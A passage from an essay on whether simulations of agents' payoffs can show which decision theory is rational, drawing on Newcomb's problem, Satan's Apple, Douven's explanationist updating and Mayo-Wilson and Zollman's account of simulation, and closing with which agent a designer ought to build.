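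In 1986 the philosopher David Gauthier proposed something closer to premise 3. He held that a disposition to choose in a certain way is rational if and only if an agent can expect it to bring her at least as much utility as any other disposition would. He later retreated from this view, and threats illustrate the difference. Suppose an attack costs a firm $100,000 and retaliating costs it another $50,000. Rivals have a 10% chance of attacking a firm that would retaliate and a 50% chance of attacking one that wouldn't. The retaliators lose $15,000 on average and the others lose $50,000, so a simulation would favour retaliation. Yet once an attack has happened, retaliating costs $50,000 and gains nothing. On Gauthier's later view, following a plan is rational only if it leaves the agent better off than if she had never adopted the plan. A firm that retaliated would lose $150,000 in total, but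 without the threat it could have lost at most $100,000, so on this view it should not retaliate.

### The causalist's reply

Defenders of CDT reason about Newcomb's problem in much the same way. They take rationality to mean making the best use of one's situation, and the prediction is already part of that situation. Barnett sets out this reasoning in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, but thinks CDT goes wrong here because it ignores how predictions and simulations reflect the agent's own choice.

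In duplicate bridge, the organisers give the same hands to players at several tables and compare only players who held the same cards, because someone can play a poor hand well and still lose points. Chloe, the two-boxer in Gallow's dialogue, likewise wants to compare only agents who faced the same box contents. A one-boxer will answer that the predictor in Newcomb's problem fills the opaque box based on how it predicts the agent will choose, so getting an empty box is not bad luck.

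A causalist can accept every step of the argument, including premise 1, and conclude that the scores favour CDT. "Guiding agents to their ends" could mean advising them once their circumstances are settled, or equipping them before that happens. If it means advising them, the relevant simulation sets each agent's act after the predictor has filled the boxes, and two-boxing scores $1,000 more than one-boxing.

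### Can the premises stand without verdicts?

A supporter of premise 3 could appeal to a general principle instead of a case, such as Greene's principle that it would be odd for rationality to hold people back. This is still an intuition, but one principle could replace many separate verdicts about cases, which would be progress.

People test such principles against cases, though. In Satan's Apple, a case from the philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many slices. Eve can eat as many as she likes, but she must leave the garden if she eats infinitely many. One more slice never turns a finite number into an infinite one, so she gains by eating each slice, whatever she does about the others. If she reasons this way about every slice, she eats them all and has to leave.

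The story has no predictor, so Eve's losses can't be blamed on a predictor who rigged the rewards. Arntzenius and his co-authors suggest that Eve suffers because she cannot bind herself to a plan. Greene rejects this excuse. In Greene's view, people who judge agents by the effects of each act should accept that rational agents can meet disaster here or, if they find that unacceptable, judge whole theories instead. Both sides agree about what happens to Eve but disagree about what it shows. A simulation in which some other agent scored higher would not settle that disagreement, and no computer could run infinitely many choices anyway.

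A supporter could also make premise 3 true by defining a "better theory" as one whose followers earn more on average. She would then need no verdicts about cases, but she would no longer contradict anyone who means something else by "rational". The essay *Decision Theory Anti-realism* takes roughly this position, comparing disputes about decision theory to debates about the best programming language.

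In another example from the same essay, someone falls from the Empire State Building, and "Floating Decision Theory" recommends floating gently to the ground. A programmer could easily write a simulation in which agents who choose to float survive and the others die. We would dismiss the result because we know, independently of the program, that a falling person can't float. The essay argues that Newcomb's problem has a similar defect, because it treats the choice as free while assuming that the agent can only do what the predictor foresaw. One commenter replied that the theory itself is not at fault, since floating would be the right choice if it were available. On either view, someone has to decide what the agent's options are before a program can score them.

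### What a run adds to deduction

A program's output follows from its rules and inputs, so a simulation looks like an ordinary argument. In *Simulation models as opaque thought experiments* (2000), Ezequiel Di Paolo, Jason Noble and Seth Bullock proposed that simulations of evolving populations are thought experiments whose consequences follow from the premises, but not obviously. Participants in a 2001 workshop disagreed about whether simulations are thought experiments. *The View from Elsewhere*, by Wheeler, Bullock and colleagues, reports that Mark Bedau endorsed the comparison and added that purely verbal theories often sound plausible until someone tries to make them concrete enough to simulate. Michael Wheeler objected that thought experiments happen in the imagination, and classed simulations with mathematical models.

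Beisbart and Norton (2012), in *Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments*, argue that even simulations that use random numbers are only long chains of inference from their authors' assumptions. They estimated π/4 (about 0.7854) by averaging a formula over random numbers. Two runs with 100 numbers gave 0.816 and 0.773, and two runs with 10,000 numbers gave 0.785 and 0.787. Someone who had never worked out π/4 could learn its approximate value from these runs, even though the computer didn't observe anything, because an inference can give us new knowledge when we didn't already know its conclusion.

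*Why computer simulations are not inferences* accepts that simulations respect the logic of valid arguments, but denies that they work like arguments in practice or produce knowledge in the same way. It classes them as "surrogate experiments". Neither account supports premise 3. If the programmer has assumed that the rational agent is the one with the highest average, running the program doesn't test that assumption.

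Running a simulation therefore adds more when its result is harder to deduce. For a single Newcomb problem, two lines of arithmetic give the average payoffs, so running the program adds nothing. But Bell and colleagues needed many thousands of runs to find out how slowly a learning program must reduce its exploration to reach the best policy in Death in Damascus.

A drawback of long simulations is that even experts may not see why they gave a particular result. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman (2020), in *The Computational Philosophy*, reply that thought experiments are often just as opaque, because we frequently can't explain why an action seems right or wrong. They also point out that others can find mistakes in a simulation if its author publishes the code.

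Mayo-Wilson and Zollman list six uses of thought experiments and argue that simulations can be better for five of them, especially when many people interact. These five include justifying claims about what would happen and showing that something is possible. The exception is eliciting normative intuitions, which are judgements about what someone ought to do, and they don't claim that simulation can replace those.

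One of their examples shows how to separate predictions from normative judgements. Kant asked what would happen if everyone broke promises whenever it was convenient. "People would stop believing promises" is a prediction that a simulation could test, while "such a world would be bad" is a normative judgement. In Newcomb's problem, "one-boxers will end up richer" is a prediction, and "taking one box is rational" is a normative judgement.

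### A comparison with rules for changing beliefs

Philosophers have also used simulations in a dispute about how to respond to evidence. Bayes' rule tells an agent how to revise her probabilities on new evidence. Igor Douven has defended an alternative, based on inference to the best explanation, that gives a bonus to the hypothesis that best explains the evidence. In Douven's simulations, agents watch tosses of a coin and try to work out its bias. Agents who use the bonus often become confident of the truth sooner than those who use Bayes' rule.

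A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose half of all coins land heads 70% of the time and the other half land heads 30% of the time. An agent sees one toss land heads. Bayes' rule raises her probability that the coin favours heads from 50% to 70%. If she adds a bonus of 0.1 to that hypothesis before rescaling her probabilities to add up to 1, she gets 75%. The error in the table is the squared difference between 1 and the probability she gives to the true hypothesis.

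| | Bayes' rule | Rule with bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Coins for which this rule is closer to the truth after one toss | 30% | 70% |
| Average error after one toss | 0.2100 | 0.2125 |
| Probability that the coin favours heads, after three heads in a row | 92.7% | 95.8% |

The bonus gives better results for most coins, but it slightly increases the average error because it adds a lot of error when the tosses are misleading. An agent who has to act once she is 95% sure acts after three heads if she uses the bonus, but has to wait longer if she uses Bayes' rule. Only 92.7% of the coins that land heads three times in a row favour heads, however, so the bonus makes her overconfident.

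The choice of coins matters too. If real coins landed on their favoured side 80% of the time, and the agents still assumed 70%, the average error after one toss would be 0.1700 for Bayes' rule and 0.1625 for the rule with the bonus.

Richard Pettigrew has replied to Douven by arguing that Bayes' rule is the only rational response to evidence. One standard argument is that an agent, judging by her own starting probabilities, will expect Bayes' rule to give her the most accurate beliefs on any of the usual measures. Douven's supporters can answer that speed sometimes matters more than average accuracy.

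So even in this simpler dispute, the winner depends on the measure and the environment. It is simpler because both sides want accurate beliefs, and the agent's rule doesn't affect which coin she gets. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's way of choosing does affect what is in the box, and the two sides disagree about whether to credit her for that.

### What simulations do well

Even where simulations cannot replace judgements about cases, writing one can improve those judgements by exposing details that the case leaves out. For example, someone programming a Newcomb simulation has to specify how the function `predict` makes its prediction. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman make the same point about Kant's example. To program it, someone has to decide who hears about a broken promise, how long people remember it and what counts as convenient.

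Running a simulation can also correct mistakes about payoffs. In repeated runs of the 2013 LessWrong tournament, the official winner had a lower average score than two programs that had finished behind it. Changing a simulation one step at a time can also show which assumption a verdict depends on. In Neal's example of two towns, one-boxers do better than two-boxers only if the experimenter pools the towns.

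Simulations are perhaps most useful for finding behaviour that nobody foresaw. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman present a model by Elliott Wagner as a story about humans learning to communicate with deceitful aliens. The aliens can see whether one object is closer than another, further away or at about the same distance, and they send one of three signals. They want humans to believe "further" when the distance is the same, "closer" when the object is further, and "the same" when it is closer.

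Under one model of learning, the aliens deceive the humans for a while, the humans catch on, and then things change again. The process is chaotic, so the slightest error about the current state makes it impossible to predict who will be ahead later. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman had expected that no meaningful signals would develop. Philosophers who guess how learning agents would fare in a Newcomb-like environment make a similar prediction and have little reason to trust it without a simulation or a proof.

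In Wheeler and colleagues' report, Anil Seth passes on an ecologist's warning that a model with many free parameters may give its author "what-you-want-is-what-you-get". One protection is to compare the model with the world. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman give the example of a 2010 polio outbreak in Tajikistan. Three teams simulated what would have happened if health workers had vaccinated children from a wider range of ages. The modellers could fit their parameters to the real outbreak and then change only the age range. One team found, rather surprisingly, that the wider range would have made almost no difference. Nobody can check a ranking of decision theories in this way, because there is no comparable record of which choices have been rational.

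### Which agent should a designer build?

Someone designing an agent for a particular purpose can make such a check. She wants to know which agent will do best in the environment where she will use it, so she can compare her simulation with records of that environment and correct the differences. She doesn't need premise 3, because her question is about success, not rationality.

Barnett distinguishes the theory that best describes ideal rationality from the theory that would be best to program into an AI system. A designer can ignore a problem that her system will never face, even though a theory of ideal rationality still has to cover it. She can therefore leave Skalse's boxes out of her test set if nobody is going to build them. Predictors and copies are harder to leave out, because Barnett expects AI systems to encounter them much more often than people do.

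Designers who disagree about rationality can often agree about what to build. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem will read the program's code before filling the boxes, even a designer who accepts CDT will build a one-boxer. Designers will disagree again if the predictor has already filled the boxes after predicting which program the designer would write, because then the designer herself faces Newcomb's problem.

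One commenter on *Decision Theory Anti-realism* thought the debate would look very different if people asked which theory to build into an agent for a given goal, but that most of them seem to want an independent fact about rationality. Another commenter compared decision theory to the study of materials before modern chemistry. Metalworkers, cooks and alchemists each classified substances in a way that was useful to them, and it might have seemed that no classification was best until chemistry provided a far better one. If decision theory is in a similar position, the fact that different agents suit different purposes today doesn't show that there is no correct theory to find.

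Scores also answer only part of the designer's question. In the example of the two firms, a program that retaliates loses $35,000 less on average than one that doesn't. A designer who cares about the harm retaliation does to others may still refuse to build it, or count that harm in the score. She can learn from the simulation how often the program would retaliate and what each attack would cost, but she has to decide how much the harm matters.
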